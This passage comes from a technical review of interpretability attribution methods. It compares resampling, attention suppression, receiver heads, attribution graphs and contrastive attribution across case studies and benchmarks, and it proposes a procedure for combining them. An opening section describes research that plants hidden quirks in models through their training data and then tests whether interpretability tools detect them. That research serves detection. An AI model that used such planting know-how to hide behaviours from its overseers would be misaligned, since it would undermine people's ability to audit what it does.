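A method that works on planted mechanisms may still fail on natural ones if the planted ones are easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. In such models, researchers know the training data and the resulting behaviour but not which components produce it.

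One study planted quirks in models using seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. It then used four white-box tools to try to discover the quirks. Success varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the base model. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Training a new model on the outputs of a model with the quirk generally made it much harder still. The tools provide clues to a behaviour instead of scores for sentences or components, so the results are only indirect evidence about attribution.

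InterpBench models may be too easy for a different reason. Their training penalises any effect of unassigned components on the output, which discourages the compensation between components seen in natural models. A method that changes one component at a time could therefore do better on these models than on natural ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic models may be easier to classify than models formed by large-scale training.

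Planted mechanisms aren't always easier to find than natural ones. Liu and Chen designed their in-range pathways to be hard to detect, and nobody knows whether natural models contain anything similar.

Failure on a simple planted mechanism is therefore usually stronger evidence against a method than success is for it. Success would be stronger evidence if the same methods did best on compiled models, trained circuits and quirks mixed into ordinary training. If the best method depended on how researchers planted the mechanism, there would be little reason to expect any of the resulting rankings of methods to hold for a natural model.

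### Counting agreement on wrong answers

MIB comes close to a direct test of agreement, since it runs gradient methods and exact patching on the same known circuit, but it includes no method that changes only the text. A study of all three kinds of method could work as follows:

1. Train models to answer questions about ten-sentence texts using a known sentence and a known set of attention heads. Use several training methods, including one that mixes the planted behaviour into ordinary training data.
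2. Add features that could mislead several methods at once. Some texts would have an irrelevant sentence in a prominent position, and some models would have an idle pathway from that sentence to the answer.
3. Have analysts who don't know the planted mechanism apply resampling, integrated gradients and attention suppression, with settings fixed in advance. Each method names the sentence it considers most responsible.
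4. Count how often all three methods name the right sentence, and how often they all name the same wrong one.

The main texts should contain only one sentence with the needed information, and the researchers should analyse texts with redundant sentences separately.

Suppose each method is wrong on 20% of texts. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong sentences, all three methods would choose the same wrong sentence with probability 0.2³ × (1/9)², or about 0.01%. They would all be right 51% of the time, so almost every unanimous answer would be correct. If the study instead found that all three were right on 60% of texts and agreed on a wrong sentence on 5%, about 8% of unanimous answers would be wrong. The study would thus measure the shared error that had to be assumed in the calculation with Bayes' rule.

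The researchers should report the share of unanimous answers that are wrong separately for each misleading feature and each training method, since an average could hide a feature that misleads all three attribution methods. They would also need many separately trained models, because running a thousand texts through one model tests only one planted mechanism. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unanimous answers are wrong, they would need about 300 independent unanimous answers with no errors.

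## How case studies combine the methods

Most case studies deal with natural models, where nobody planted the mechanism, so researchers can't check an explanation against a known answer. Instead, they apply several methods to one output and look for an account that fits all the results. Bogdan and colleagues did this for one of their 20 reasoning traces, using resampling, receiver heads and attention suppression.

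### How many bits are in 66666?

The problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the five digits make 5 × 4 = 20 bits, including any leading zeros. The first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

The trace runs as follows, with sentences numbered from 0:

- Sentences 5–11: the model counts five digits and concludes that the answer is 20.
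- Sentence 12: it wonders whether this is right, and suggests converting the number or checking for a leading zero.
- Sentence 13: it proposes calculating the decimal value and finding how many bits that needs.
- Sentences 14–41: it gets 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and concludes that the answer is 19.
- Sentences 42–45: it notices that 19 conflicts with 20.
- Sentences 46–63: it repeats the calculation and gets 19 again.
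- Sentences 64–66: it asks why the answers differ and suggests that leading zeros don't count.

The share of rollouts that reach 19 steadily declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answers miss this sentence's importance, as they can miss any plan that the model hasn't yet carried out.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two proposed converting the number, either to decimal or "step by step", and led to the right answer. The other three led to a wrong one, even though one of them began by noting that 6 is 0110 in binary, which includes the zero that explains the mistake. Five examples are too few to estimate how often this happens.

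The idea of checking may have begun before sentence 13, despite that sentence's high score, because sentence 12 already suggests a conversion. Suppose that after sentence 12 the model proposes the decimal conversion 40% of the time, and that it is right 95% of the time if it does and 30% if it doesn't. Its accuracy after sentence 12 is then 56%, and sentence 13, which proposes the conversion, raises this to 95%. If the model would have proposed the conversion 30% of the time without sentence 12, then sentence 12 raised accuracy only from about 50% to 56%. Resampling gives most of the credit to the point where the model took one of several routes, even if an earlier sentence made that route more likely.

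### Blocks and links in the same trace

Attention from the top 32 receiver heads peaks at sentences that start a calculation or state a conclusion. Bogdan and colleagues use these peaks to divide the trace into blocks. Sentences 13–19 set up the decimal formula, 20–33 calculate it, and 34–41 find the number of bits. Sentences 42–45 describe the discrepancy, 46–58 repeat the decimal calculation, and 59–62 check the number of bits again.

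A reader could draw nearly the same boundaries from phrases such as "Let me compute each term". The blocks are therefore weak evidence about the model's internals unless they match the attention scores better than boundaries drawn from the text alone. Bogdan and colleagues already had data for a similar check on the links between sentences, because they asked GPT-4o to label each sentence and list the earlier sentences on which that sentence depended. Comparing those lists with the suppression scores would show how many links are visible in the text.

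Using attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues found five links they considered important. Three concern the conflicting answers. Sentence 12, which expresses doubt about the answer 20, affects sentence 43, which gives 19, and sentence 66, which explains the difference. Sentence 43 in turn affects sentence 65, a question about why the answers differ. The other two links start at sentence 32, where the model first gets 419,430. They lead to sentence 46, which states a plan to check the calculations, and to sentence 59, which confirms them.

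The results for receiver heads and suppression overlap more than chance would predict. The blocks start at sentences 13, 20, 34, 42, 46 and 59, and Bogdan and colleagues' account of them ends with the explanation in sentence 66. The suppression links involve sentences 12, 32, 43, 46, 59, 65 and 66. The two lists of seven share three sentences, while two random lists of seven from the first 74 sentences would share about 0.7 on average. However, the same researchers drew up both lists while studying the same trace, so the overlap is not an independent test.

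Sentence 13 starts a block and has the highest resampling score, but it is not in any of the five links. This is possibly because the fixed text after sentence 13 already carries out its plan, so the model can continue the calculation without attending to the plan.

This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. If suppression had linked sentence 13 to sentence 43, a researcher could have presented that as agreement between the methods. The list also doesn't show that sentence 13's effects were small, because Bogdan and colleagues selected links that were local maxima, meaning sentence pairs that scored higher than neighbouring pairs. The first 74 sentences form 2,701 pairs. If the scores were random, a pair would outscore all eight neighbours one time in nine, which would give about 300 local maxima. Real scores probably vary more smoothly and have fewer maxima, but there may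 still be many to choose from.

The account is also simpler than the trace. Bogdan and colleagues describe sentence 66 as the final resolution, but the model returns to 20 bits in sentence 68, and sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct. The rollouts do not all reach 19 until after sentence 73.

A new intervention could test the account. If the model repeats its calculation because 20 conflicts with 19, removing the first answer should make the repetition less common. A researcher could remove any mention of 20 bits from sentences 8–12, keep the decimal calculation, and let the model continue from sentence 42. Because a hand-written edit may have little effect, the researcher should also try versions the model produced by resampling.

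### Attribution graphs and the capital of Texas

Researchers at Anthropic instead start by mapping a model's internal computation to form a hypothesis, then intervene to test it. They describe the mapping in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a more interpretable component, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. The transcoder's units, called features, often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output.

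*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

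The graph is a hypothesis for two reasons. First, it describes the replacement model, which can behave differently from the original. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for its best replacement model. Second, the method holds attention weights fixed at the values they had on the prompt, so the graph can show what information a head moved from "Dallas", but not why the head attended there. *Circuit Tracing* lists these missing attention circuits among its limitations.

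Anthropic's researchers test their graphs by changing features in the original model. If the Texas features are an intermediate step, suppressing them should make "Austin" less likely.

*ADAG* (2026), which presents a way to group and label features automatically, shows how mixed such results can be. It asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question about Dallas and changes the activity of one group of features at a time, a technique called steering. These are the results for three of the groups:

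| Label of the steered group | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| Western state capitals | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.4% |
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |

The second row supports the two-step account, because the model names the state instead when the researchers disturb the features for naming a capital. The third row is harder to interpret because "Austin" remains the most likely answer. The group might contain only some of the information about Texas, the steering might have been too weak, or the model might also use a shortcut from Dallas. The first row shows that a group with a relevant-sounding label can have almost no effect. *ADAG* reports many groups like this, with labels about other states and their capitals.

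Researchers also need to test the labels they give features, because a feature that seems to represent Texas might respond to any place name in that position. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five variations of each prompt that keep its structure but change its content. A researcher can then see whether a feature responds to the concept or to the structure.

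Some studies use graphs without testing them by intervention. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, rightly describes its graphs as showing recurring concepts, not causal mechanisms. One of the three models had no suitable transcoder, so the researchers passed its responses through a related model and analysed that model's activations. They also selected 20 responses with high scores for inattention but made no similar graphs for attentive responses, so they can't tell whether the recurring concepts are related to inattention.

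### Failures on realistic benchmarks

Attribution graphs for features usually cover short prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, wanted to explain mistakes on standard benchmarks, including one whose prompts averaged over 12,000 tokens. They looked for the first wrong token in a response and for an alternative that would have put the model back on track. They then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two logits:

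difference = logit of the wrong token − logit of the alternative

A positive score means that part of the prompt favoured the mistake. In one case, a user asked for a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan without any commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma; the alternative was "and".

Tan and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on 60 randomly chosen failures. They masked the highest-scoring tokens in each prompt until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

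| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, another relevance method | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradients | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Both relevance methods clearly did better than plain gradients, but the difference between the two relevance methods is small. Like the evaluation of AttriCoT, the comparison has no random ranking as a baseline. The test also counts a success whenever the wrong token loses first place, even if the right token doesn't replace it. Masking part of an instruction could displace the wrong token just by making the prompt strange.

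Tan and colleagues could use only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark, mostly because they couldn't find a single alternative token that corrected the rest. The cases are therefore not typical failures, and they provide little evidence about mistakes that build up over several steps. In a check on 12 cases, Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives per case. On average, 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same, so the results depended somewhat on the choice of alternative.

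Tan and colleagues interpret the comma example in two ways. In their main analysis, they conclude that the smaller model gave too little weight to the word "commas", because the word had a clearly negative score in a larger model but not in the smaller one. When they compare methods, they favour relevance over gradients because relevance assigns more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". Both interpretations could be right if the instruction had a large score with the wrong sign, so that mentioning commas made a comma more likely. But if researchers treat a low score as evidence of a flaw in the model and a high score as evidence that the method works, almost any result can seem informative.

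Their annotators also struggled to interpret the scores consistently. Two people independently judged whether attribution revealed each failure and, if so, whether the model had neglected relevant words, relied on irrelevant ones, or both. Before discussing the categories, they agreed on 39% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark and the question. With three equally common categories, random labels would agree on a third of cases. After discussion, their agreement on coding problems rose to 88% for the first question and 83% for the second. Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels describe the model correctly.

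### Repeating an analysis with other methods

Another way to use several methods is to repeat a whole analysis with each one and see which conclusions change. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) did this in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*. They trained a linear model to predict brain activity from a language model's activations, using brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. They then asked which words mattered for this prediction and which mattered for the language model's next-word predictions.

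The main analysis used integrated gradients and found that the two tasks relied on largely different words. Gradient times input and SmoothGrad gave the same main result. The sets of words that made up the top 10% of each task's attribution had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.1 to 0.2.

Some results about the position of important words depended on the attribution method. For Llama3.2-1B, integrated gradients gave high scores to words at several separate distances from the end of the text, with low scores in between. The pattern also appeared with gradient times input but disappeared with SmoothGrad. Proietti and colleagues conclude that it came from an interaction between the model and this text, which raw gradients amplified, rather than from a stable property of the model.

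SmoothGrad alone couldn't establish this, because its averaging can remove any fine pattern, real or spurious. The methods aren't independent either, since this version of SmoothGrad averages integrated gradients. It also used five integration steps instead of 20, so the added noise wasn't the only difference. The conclusion is more convincing because the pattern also disappeared with shorter contexts and in a second dataset of autobiographical stories.

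SmoothGrad changed other results too. For Mamba-1.4B, integrated gradients showed no clear peak at the start of the text when the model predicted the next word, but the other two methods did. Proietti and colleagues take this to mean that the peak exists but is unstable. They also report that the start of the text generally matters more for predicting the next word than for predicting brain activity, but three models showed the opposite with SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad therefore revealed one pattern, removed another and reversed a third. A rule set in advance for when to rely on smoothed results would help, because otherwise a researcher can accept them when they support the conclusion and dismiss them as exceptions when they don't.

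Proietti and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring words to see whether they mattered. For next-word prediction, this increased the model's error far more than replacing random words did. For predicting brain activity, however, replacing random words also greatly reduced accuracy, so this check gives less support to the scores for that task.

### Choosing the case and the story afterwards

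A researcher who looks through enough traces can easily find a striking case. Suppose three methods each pick one sentence at random from a 144-sentence trace. The chance that at least two pick the same sentence is about 2%. Across 20 traces, the chance of at least one such match is about 34%. If the researcher also counts neighbouring sentences, such as 12 and 13, as a match, the chance rises to about 70%.

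This calculation shows why it matters how a case is chosen, though it doesn't show that the base-16 case is a coincidence. For a figure of attention patterns, Bogdan and colleagues used the problem whose number came first alphabetically, and chose between its correct and incorrect traces at random. They don't give a similar rule for choosing the base-16 trace.

Researchers also choose settings, such as how many receiver heads to include. Bogdan and colleagues used the top 16 receiver heads to compare sentence types, the top 32 in the case study, and the top 64 to compare attention with resampling. There may be good reasons for each number, but every setting that researchers can change after seeing the results gives them another chance to make the methods match.

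Case studies are also easy to fit into a story because a researcher can explain each method's result separately. If the methods agree, the researcher can count this as support for the story. If they disagree, the researcher can say that one measures direct effects and the other total effects. Both explanations can be correct, but a result gives little support to a story that would also have fit the opposite result. To test the story, the researcher has to say beforehand which results would count against it.

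### A procedure for combining the methods

These examples suggest the following procedure, using the sentences of a reasoning trace as the units:

1. Fix the question and the unit, and choose the trace by a rule that doesn't depend on the attribution scores.
2. Write down what each method should show if the hypothesis is right, and what would count against it.
3. Use inexpensive methods to find candidate sentences, and add some that those methods ranked low.
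4. Resample the candidates with new rollouts.
5. Block attention or change activations to find how the confirmed sentences affect later text.
6. Compare each result with sentences or pairs in similar positions.
7. Report every method and setting tried, including the ones that disagreed.

For the base-16 trace, one hypothesis is that sentence 13 matters because it leads the model to convert the number to decimal. If so, resampled rollouts that never convert it should be less accurate. Suppressing attention to sentence 13 should affect the next sentence or two, where the model decides to follow the plan, but have little effect once the calculation has started. A strong effect on sentence 66 would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis gives no clear prediction for receiver heads, because attention to sentence 13 doesn't show whether that sentence changed the answer.

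The order of the steps depends mostly on how much compute each one takes. The table gives rough figures for an average trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, assuming each rollout is as long as the part of the trace it replaces.

| Method | Work required | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads | 1 forward pass | 4,200 read |
| Attention suppression | About 144 forward passes | 610,000 read |
| Resampling every sentence | Up to 14,400 rollouts | 30 million written |

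The difference in time is larger than the difference in token counts because a model can read all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to write new ones one at a time. Attention can take even less compute than the table shows if the researcher saves the scores while the model writes the trace.

Bogdan and colleagues suggest that receiver heads could be useful because they take so little compute. However, the correlation between receiver-head and resampling scores is 0.22. If both were roughly normally distributed, the top tenth of sentences by attention would contain only about 18% of the top tenth by resampling, compared with 10% for a random selection. Attention alone would miss most of the sentences the researcher wants to find. Some of those misses would come from noise in the resampling scores, but the researcher can't tell which.

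For questions about the final answer, resampling at wider intervals is a better way to screen. Starting 100 rollouts at every sixth sentence takes 2,400 rollouts. If the answers change sharply within two of the intervals, resampling the five sentences inside each takes another 1,000. The total is less than a quarter of the rollouts needed to resample at every sentence. This approach can miss opposite changes that cancel out within an interval, and it won't find sentences that affect later reasoning but not the answer.

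New rollouts are important in step 4 because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. To confirm ten candidates and ten controls, a researcher needs 100 rollouts with each sentence and 100 without it, or 4,000 in total. Neighbouring sentences need fewer, because the rollouts that start after one sentence also serve as those that start before the next. If few replacements differ in meaning from the original, the researcher will need more rollouts. It also helps to check whether the removed idea returns later, as *Thought Branches* does by resampling repeatedly.

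In step 5, a narrower form of suppression can connect the results of different methods. Blocking attention to sentence 12 in every head shows that the sentence affects sentence 66, but not which heads carry the effect. The researcher could block attention in the receiver heads alone, then in the same number of other heads from the same layers. If only blocking the receiver heads has a strong effect, they are probably part of the route. If both interventions have equal effects, the attention peaks don't identify a special route. This takes only two more forward passes for each sentence.

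Controls should match the distance between sentences as well as their position. The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 spans 54 sentences, and the first 74 sentences contain 20 pairs that far apart. Even if nothing distinguished this pair, it would have the highest suppression score of the 20 about one time in 20. Having the highest score would therefore be reasonable evidence for a link that the researcher had predicted, but not for one chosen because it scored highest in a search of many links. For sentence 13, suitable controls would be proposals to try a new approach at a similar point in the model's other traces.

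The final report should give enough detail for readers to interpret the disagreements. For the base-16 trace, it would give all the suppression scores for sentence 13, not only the five selected links. Readers could then see whether sentence 13 had weak effects on later sentences or whether neighbouring pairs just scored slightly higher.
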